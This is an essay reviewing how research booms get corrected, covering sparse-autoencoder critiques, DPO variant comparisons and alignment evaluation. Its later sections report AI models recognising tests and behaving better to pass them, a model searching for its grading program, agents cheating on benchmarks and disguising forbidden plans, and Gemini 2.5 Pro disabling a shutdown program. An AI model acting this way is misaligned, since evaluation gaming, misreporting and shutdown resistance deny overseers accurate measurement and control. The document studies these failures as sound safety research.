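- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

Matryoshka SAEs are instead meant to reduce absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one covers the case. For example, a feature for words that start with L might not fire on "lion" because "lion" has a feature of its own. Training discourages this by making the SAE rebuild the activations several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger and larger parts.

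### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check an SAE against them. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, they should help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model to comply with them.

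The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that hold only in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to use accidental patterns.

The training set had 4,046 prompts from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with other jailbreaks. It included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding request in capital letters. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

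The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

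In another experiment, the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, though the second drop shrank to 0.039 after the extra chat training. The SAEs had therefore discarded some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues moved their main effort away from SAEs but kept them as a tool. They write that their own result wouldn't have been enough to change course, but other teams had reported disappointing results on different kinds of probing, on removing knowledge from models and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations). The steering result is contested, since *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply entitled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple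 baselines*.

### Whether probing tests the decomposition

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

Suppose that whether a request is harmful depends a little on each of 200 concepts. A perfect SAE would have a feature for every one of them, but a probe limited to 20 of those features would still miss most of what matters. It would do worse than an ordinary probe, which could add up all 200 concepts.

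Marks thinks the experiments tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He adds that when a method outside interpretability wins, people should lower their hopes for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs. He counts a linear probe used only to classify as such a method.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the decision was based on many results, including known faults in SAEs such as absorption and missing features. He would have been happy if the SAE probes had come close. A clear gap on a task people care about looked bad to him, whether it meant that the SAEs were poor or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts.

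The 20-feature probe is weak evidence about the decomposition, for the reason Marks gives. But his objection doesn't apply to the experiment on reconstructions, where the probe could use everything in *x̂* and a perfect SAE would have lost nothing. The drop of four or five hundredths is direct evidence that these SAEs miss some relevant information, though not much.

A commenter on the post raised the related concern that the model's own concept might be close to harmful intent without matching the labels people gave the prompts. An SAE that found the model's concept would then lose to a probe trained on the human labels, even though the model's concept is what interpretability researchers want to find. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test because the correct answer would depend on what the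 model does rather than on a person's definition.

### SAEs on data with known features

If researchers generate artificial activations from known features, they can check whether an SAE finds those features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

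In the harder version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four SAEs' reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs found only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK found 43%.

These figures are largely compatible, because an SAE could explain over half the variance by finding only the common features. The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The features these SAEs found were mostly common ones.

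The easier version is stronger evidence, because all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, wrong combinations can reconstruct the data fairly well. TopK found 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

It is unclear how far this result applies to real models. When Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK on real activations, it showed no similar advantage over simple baselines, and they concluded that its success was an artefact of the artificial setup. But if TopK's success doesn't carry over to real models, the failure of the other three might not either. The artificial experiment still shows that good reconstruction isn't sufficient evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

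### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by limiting what an SAE could learn. In the first, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder trained. In the second, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

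They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several measures. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the best one or five features identify a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing tested whether changing features could alter one fact about a subject and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

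The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
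| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the version with fixed directions and the editing score from the one with nearly fixed directions, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across the models and layers they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. If training made no difference, only one or two of each 30 should have been significant.

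The baseline's nearly fixed directions can still move a long way towards real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, to a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to such a feature, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the single-feature probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

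The interpretability scores should be interpreted with similar care. The baseline that scored 0.87 had a fully trained encoder, which is the part that decides when a feature fires. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one.

Even so, the baselines seriously undermine the use of these scores as proof that an SAE has found a model's concepts. In single-feature probing, an SAE with completely random directions kept about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

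### How reliable the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the closest thing to a reply, audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and checked whether those with higher benchmark scores had found the features more accurately. Sparse probing did fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the single-feature probing score and accuracy when the concept was a single feature that the SAE should have learned. High probing scores are therefore some evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even if random directions also score well.

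Sparse probing is too noisy to detect small differences, though. Chanin ran the single-feature test five times on the same SAE and calculated that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The trained SAE's lead over random directions was 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a gap this small may still be mostly noise. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect a difference of 0.004, so it would give a much better comparison with the random baselines.

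Two other tests in SAEBench did badly. One measures how well an SAE removes a misleading association from a classifier, and it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the true features. The other measures whether removing features damages one concept without damaging related ones. When the largest number of features was removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

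Another way to check SAEs is to train several with different seeds and see whether the same features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the activations of GPT-2, a small, old language model. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Random directions would almost never match that closely, so training must have moved these SAEs towards the same directions.

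This seems to conflict with what Korznikov and colleagues found, but they saw good reconstruction with most directions still near their random starting points after 5–10% of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that the reconstruction of SAEs trained with little computation could look finished while the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. Good reconstruction may come before reproducible features, in which case training stops too early for many SAEs trained with little computation.

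The features that didn't recur mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Switching off recurring features damaged the reconstruction more than switching off four times as many non-recurring ones. But recurrence varies a lot between settings. Chanin cites an earlier study in which only about 30% of features were shared between seeds. A recurring feature also isn't necessarily one the model uses, since every SAE in such a test is trained with the same loss and could make the same mistake.

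### When you don't know what to look for

A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE learns its features without labels, and they can include concepts that nobody was looking for. In the exchange with Marks and Nanda, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire called this kind of learning "the only way to actually learn something new".

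In the DeepMind project, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they corrected the data before the final comparison. The SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probes' success. The team thinks it could have found the problem without SAEs, because another group had found similar errors by reading the texts on which a linear probe gave its highest scores.

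Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got a more impressive result. They studied models that became broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples. By comparing SAE features before and after that training, they found a feature that was associated with a "toxic persona" and strongly affected the misbehaviour. They didn't need labelled examples of that persona in advance.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He thinks most of it comes from cases where people know what they want to remove but lack data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If every doctor in the data is a man, the labels can't separate gender from profession, but a person can recognise the SAE features for gender and switch them off. Marks grants that deleting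 gendered words also works well in this example. One commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

For these uses, SAEs should be compared with other ways of exploring a model or dataset, such as clustering, searching the training data, or having a language model read examples. SAEs haven't clearly outperformed those methods either. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for the SAE methods in a game where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective.

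People still use SAEs in 2026. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies them to neural networks that solve physics equations. Different seeds gave rather different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but one measure of the concentration of the features' effects stayed stable when the physics networks were retrained. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses SAE features to compare a model before and after an attempt to remove knowledge from it, and tests those features against the raw activations on the same queries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to improve the method. All three are research papers, so they are weaker evidence of lasting value than routine use by people who don't study SAEs would be.

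### How far the comparison with architecture search goes

The random baselines for SAEs resemble those for neural architecture search in several ways.

| | Architecture search | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers made random | The choice of architecture | The encoder or the feature directions |
| What they left intact | Options designed by people, and full training | The trained language model and the rest of the SAE |
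| Result | Random choice came close on accuracy | Random parts came close on some scores, not on reconstruction |
| Simple rival | Well-tuned networks designed by people | Linear probes |
| First random baselines | Two to three years into the boom | Under two years, with untrained language models |

In both cases, random choices did well because they started from good material. For SAEs, that material is the trained language model's activations, which contain so much information about the text that even a random direction picks up some of it. Sparse probing then chooses the best of 73,728 such directions for each concept. This gives random features a large advantage, of the same kind that comes from picking the best of 20 architectures.

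Small variants are also hard to rank in both fields. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and on 9 of the others, a different version won with each seed.

The comparison with architecture search fails because the scores play different roles. Architecture search exists to produce accurate networks, so if a random architecture is just as accurate, you can use it instead. SAE researchers want to know what a model is representing, and interpretability and probing scores are only proxies for that. When a partly random SAE matches a trained one on these scores, either the trained SAE has learned little or the scores can't detect what it has learned, and neither is a reason to use the random SAE instead.

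Training also clearly improves an SAE's performance on its own training objective. Explained variance was 0.852 for the trained SAE and 0.570 for one with fixed random directions. The architecture search algorithms, by contrast, barely beat random choice even on the accuracy they were designed to maximise.

Some SAE research already uses random baselines as a control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones. But architecture search researchers also had a table of true scores for real networks, which let them trace much of the trouble to weight sharing. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is artificial data, which researchers generate by assuming the superposition hypothesis is true. Without a real model whose features are known, they can't tell how much of the trouble comes from the SAEs, the tests,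 or the assumption that a model has a single correct list of features.

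## What corrects a boom in machine learning and in alignment research

Researchers studying SAEs had no list of true features to check their results against, but DeepMind's team still found enough evidence to change course about a year and a half into the boom. Earlier booms ended or changed direction because researchers shared a measure of success and could repeat each other's experiments cheaply, users dropped methods that didn't work, rival methods took over the same task, and people could earn credit for a negative result. Alignment research has all of these to some extent, but mostly for failures that people can already observe.

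### What ended earlier booms

A shared measure lets researchers see clearly when one method does worse than another. Architecture search had test error on CIFAR-10, GANs had FID, and self-supervised learning had the ImageNet linear probe. All three measures had faults, but a team with a bad score couldn't easily dismiss it. Alignment researchers have benchmarks for many specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as complying with jailbreaks, but none for work that nobody can check.

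Capsule networks were easy to replicate because they ran on small images, and released weights let one team compare twelve self-supervised encoders without retraining them. Google's free collection of SAEs did much the same for interpretability. The hardest experiments to repeat are those on a company's most capable models, because outsiders usually can't retrain them, look inside them or switch off their safeguards. Companies can partly make up for this by testing each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies did so in early summer 2025, with some safeguards disabled. They looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Each company used its own tests, so the exercise provided a second assessment of the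 models but didn't replicate a published result.

Users correct a field because they have little reason to stay loyal to a method. People who needed image classifiers for phones kept MobileNet, and people who wanted pictures moved from GANs to diffusion models. But most people who use SAEs are researchers who study them. A company that wants to detect harmful requests is a more demanding user, and when DeepMind's team tested SAEs on that task, they did worse than linear probes.

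Linear probes were also a rival method for the same task, just as diffusion models were a rival to GANs and ordinary convolutional networks were a rival to capsule networks. For some alignment tasks, there is no strong rival method. If nobody has a good way to find a goal that a model is hiding, a weak method can stay popular.

Researchers get uneven credit for negative results in both fields. The comparison of GAN losses appeared at a leading conference, and the SimSiam team could present the removal of a component as a new method. In alignment, many negative results come out as forum posts, which are quick to publish but bring less formal credit. DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. One commenter thanked Nanda and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If so, other researchers are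 probably repeating work that someone has already abandoned.

### Preference training

Preference training is the part of alignment research most like ordinary machine learning, since it has standard datasets and companies sell products that depend on it. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score higher. At first, they usually used an algorithm called PPO, which is complicated to run.

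Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, does without the reward model. For each pair of answers it minimises

−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)) − log(*π*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>))]),

where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, *π* is the probability the model gives an answer, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it gave before this training, and *σ* converts a number to a probability. Suppose training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The part in square brackets is then log 4, or 1.39. If *β* is 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. If *β* is 0.1, it has only fallen to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model further from where it started.

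Within about a year, researchers had changed almost every part of this formula. IPO uses a squared error, KTO trains on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs, and SimPO drops *π*<sub>ref</sub> and divides by the length of the answer.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen preference-training algorithms under equal conditions. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. For each algorithm, they talked to the inventors, chose three settings and tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations. The study took over 3,500 training runs.

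IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and best-of-*N* cloning were consistently among the best. Best-of-*N* cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and Zoph and Le used it to train the network that designed their architectures. As in metric learning, an old and simple method did about as well as newer ones when all of them had the same chance to be tuned.

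This study's results are stronger evidence for which methods form the leading group than for how those methods rank within it. Spangher and colleagues measured how often each trained model beat the original on 200 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Another language model judged the comparisons, and they estimate it was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a model that really wins 70% of comparisons will appear to win 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, which ordinary DPO doesn't do. Three settings may be too few to find PPO's best performance.

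### Whether the DPO variants helped

Evidence against the variants came early. *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods separately on school mathematics problems, and plain DPO scored 58.9%, against 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. A month later, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reported that DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO scored within 0.05 points at their best settings. DPO got worse much faster than the other two when the settings were slightly off, so those variants were easier to use.

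The largest comparison of variants is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and each of 19 alternatives, using five seeds per method. None of the alternatives was significantly better at school mathematics, and the paper likens this to the finding that newer GAN losses didn't consistently beat the original. But the experiment could detect only large gains. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons set a strict threshold for significance. By a rough calculation, a variant had to lead by about six points to reach that threshold, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points wasn't significant.

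SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, but this may reflect its settings. The paper lists a single *β* of 0.1. SimPO divides by length, which makes the numbers in its loss much smaller, so a value that suits DPO is probably wrong for SimPO. The choice of loss also mattered much less outside the task the models had trained on. Five training methods differed by 19.3 points on school mathematics but only 0.54 on competition mathematics.

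Tuning DPO can matter more than deciding whether to use it. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates that a model trained with the best learning rate and *β* would win 84.5% of comparisons with one trained with the worst. A model trained with DPO would win 73.3% of comparisons with the same model before preference training. If that second figure refers to the best settings, the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings also didn't transfer reliably to other model sizes or datasets.

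Researchers kept proposing new variants anyway. *ξ-DPO* (May 2026) reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over another variant on one model, and a slightly worse result than that variant on another model. It also claims to need little tuning, a sensible goal given what the earlier comparisons found. The negative results seem to have changed what some researchers aim for without much reducing the number of new loss functions.

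Preference training also shows how a shared measure can mislead. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, higher scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models for training. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes models trained with PPO that scored well on AlpacaEval, an automated chat benchmark, but rambled and behaved oddly in use.

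Users notice rambling, but they are much less likely to notice a confident, pleasant and wrong answer about a subject they don't know. Paying customers therefore do more to correct preference training's effects on style than its effects on honesty, which worry alignment researchers more.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Some researchers think alignment differs in kind from the rest of machine learning because the behavior of future systems matters most, and nobody can test those systems yet. Serious failures may also be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only a 9.5% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Over ten million conversations, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

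A further problem is that a language model may recognise a test and behave better. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The problem has no parallel in the four booms, since an image classifier doesn't work differently when somebody is measuring it.

In a September 2025 paper with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared an early and a late version of an experimental model from one long run of reinforcement learning. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Apollo's head describes these results in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025).

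The paper also tested whether evaluation awareness changes what models do. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed reasoning about evaluation from a model's chain of thought, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the study's alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness. Awareness still rose during training after the researchers removed every example that mentioned evaluation, so it didn't come only from copying those examples.

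A simple model shows how this could mislead a whole boom. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *q*. If it recognises a fraction *a* of tests, the measured rate is

*m* = *q*(1 − *a*).

Suppose the true rate *q* is 10% and the recognition rate *a* is 20%, so the measured rate is 8%. Method A halves the true rate to 5%, and the measured rate falls to 4%. Method B leaves the true rate at 10% but raises recognition to 60%, and the measured rate also falls to 4%. Equal tuning, more seeds and a random baseline won't distinguish the two methods, because those comparisons all use the same faulty measurement.

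*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of three companies' model families, but the Anthropic comparison runs from a small model, Haiku, to a large one, Opus, so size may explain part of that rise.

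These figures describe an ability that models show when asked directly. A model in the middle of a task might never consider the question, or might consider it without changing its behaviour. The ability is also hard to measure. Every model judged sessions written by one particular Claude model to be the most like real use, and which model had written a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. A set of questions that worked well on one model could also work poorly on another. A comparison that mixed sessions from different models, or used one fixed set of questions, could therefore rank models wrongly.

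### The case that alignment differs only in degree

Bad proxies are common in ordinary machine learning too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes whether a test measures the intended property from whether its setting resembles real use. FID could improve without the pictures looking better, so it didn't reliably measure the intended property. The setting was the problem with the ImageNet linear probe, where a lead on ordinary photographs didn't carry over to sketches. Researchers found both faults by adding other tests, and alignment researchers can do the same.

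Anthropic's researchers have already repaired one test in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test and on one saying it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model less likely to think it was in a test, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

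The 8% isn't an exact measure of what the model would do in real use, because the repair was only partial and changing a model's activations may affect more than its suspicion. But the experiment showed that 0% was wrong, which is enough for a useful negative result, and it used a simple method that other researchers can copy.

Much of this research doesn't need access to a company's private models either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and found evaluation awareness in them too. It warns that different tests of evaluation awareness measure only partly related things, so a reassuring score on one test doesn't rule the problem out. More open experiments should help with this ordinary measurement problem.

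This argument is persuasive for failures that researchers know how to provoke, but weaker if a model hides its awareness of being tested as well as its misbehaviour. Hobbhahn worries that every proposed fix might make evaluation awareness less visible without making it less common. If 20% of a model's written reasoning mentions a test, nobody knows how far to trust the other 80%. People could always check FID by looking at the images, but without a similar check for hidden awareness, researchers could keep improving their tests for years without learning how much they still miss.

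### Automated researchers on ten measured failures

AI systems can now do some alignment research, so the quality of the measures matters more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models against ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the results.

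Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) of these fractions. If a method achieves 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on a few benchmarks and ignoring the rest. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

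For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the team applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with the methods also did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. These results are much better evidence than most papers in the earlier booms offered, because the improvement had to hold up on tests the agents hadn't worked on.

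The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight alignment researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The team acknowledges both problems.

The agents also behaved rather like researchers in a boom. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. The lack of variety did no obvious harm, since variety had no clear relation to performance, and on two failures the agents switched to a different kind of training when it scored better. If a problem had no score to prompt such a switch, agents that start from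 the popular literature might keep producing variations on it indefinitely, at low cost and in large numbers.

The team also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent cheated in a familiar way, by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In the others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Of the cheating attempts, only lucky reruns came near the top of a leaderboard.

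A new benchmark and a simulated conversation are reasonable tests of whether a small model has stopped agreeing with users' mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how a model will behave when it works unsupervised for days. The team didn't check whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which capable models usually go through.

In one experiment closer to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, Petri was no longer an independent test. But the team rejected methods that made the model more aware of evaluations, which guards against the kind of false success Method B would have, as long as the team's measure of awareness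 works.

Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Agents have no score to improve in those cases. Faster research on the measured failures could even make models look safer than they are, if people judge overall safety by the ten scores that are rising.

### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

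Through early 2024, interpretability researchers at DeepMind judged SAEs by their reconstruction error, which they could reduce without knowing what a given error meant or how small it had to be. Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in that half-year. The team learned more when it asked what SAEs were good for and tried them on practical tasks.

It now recommends that researchers start with the real goal, such as making a future model believe that it isn't in a test. They then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, and where success would make them more confident about reaching the goal. They first try the methods that take the least effort. If they are exploring out of curiosity, they check after a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, whether they have found anything that helps with such a task.

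In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. While solving mathematics problems, it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after being asked to allow it. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning was much faster than an elaborate study of the model's activations would have been, but it worked only because the model had written its reasons down.

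This approach brings several of the usual corrections into interpretability. It gives different methods a common task, makes comparison with simple baselines routine and lets a team find out quickly when it is wrong. But it depends heavily on the choice of task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore keeps looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and changes the task when that happens.

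Critics object that this could rule out the most important research. One commenter on the post argues that nobody could have predicted how the work of Newton or Darwin would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years discourages deep scientific work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the case for judging interpretability by safety tasks appealing but "quietly broken". The history of deep networks partly supports the critics, since for two decades these networks would have failed almost any short trial.

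The DeepMind team accepts that the objection may be right and wants some of the field to keep doing basic research. It argues that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many people, so the next researcher should lean towards practical tasks. That argument depends on how people are currently divided between approaches, and it could stop being true as they respond to it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on this kind of interpretability, a sizeable group in a small field but far from everyone.

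### How long the first correction took

The table gives the time from the paper that started each line of work to the first strong negative comparison. For GANs and DPO, that comparison was unfavorable to the newer variants but not to the original method.

| Method | First paper | First strong negative comparison | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | June 2014 | November 2017, newer losses against the original | 41 |
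| Architecture search | November 2016 | February 2019, search against random choice | 27 |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | July 2019, routing against random connections | 21 |
| DPO | May 2023 | June 2024, tuned variants against plain DPO | 13 |
| SAEs | October 2023 | March 2025, SAEs against linear probes | 17 |

The two alignment methods had the shortest times to a first correction, so these cases don't suggest that alignment research is slower to produce one. But the times depend on which papers you count. Counting from the Wasserstein GAN, in January 2017, would cut the GAN figure from 41 months to 10. Counting to the test of SAEs on untrained language models, in January 2025, would cut the SAE figure by two months.

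The alignment methods are also the newest. Among the three older booms, the first correction came sooner in each later one, and the 2025 retest of small reasoning models took about three months. Cheaper computing, shared code and faster publication could explain the whole difference between the fields. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the field from the effect of the date.

The table also leaves out any boom that never had a strong negative comparison. Contrastive learning is missing because its simple methods held up when people tested them. An alignment method that nobody has tested properly would be missing too, so readers can't tell from the table whether an absent method held up or was never properly tested. A fair comparison of the fields would start with a list of methods chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, and would count the ones still untested.

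A first correction also applies only to the question that the researchers tested. Even if SAEs do worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests, they could still be useful for finding a hidden goal that nobody had thought to label. The probes that outperformed them, even with a nearly perfect score, could also fail on a later model that represents its intentions differently.
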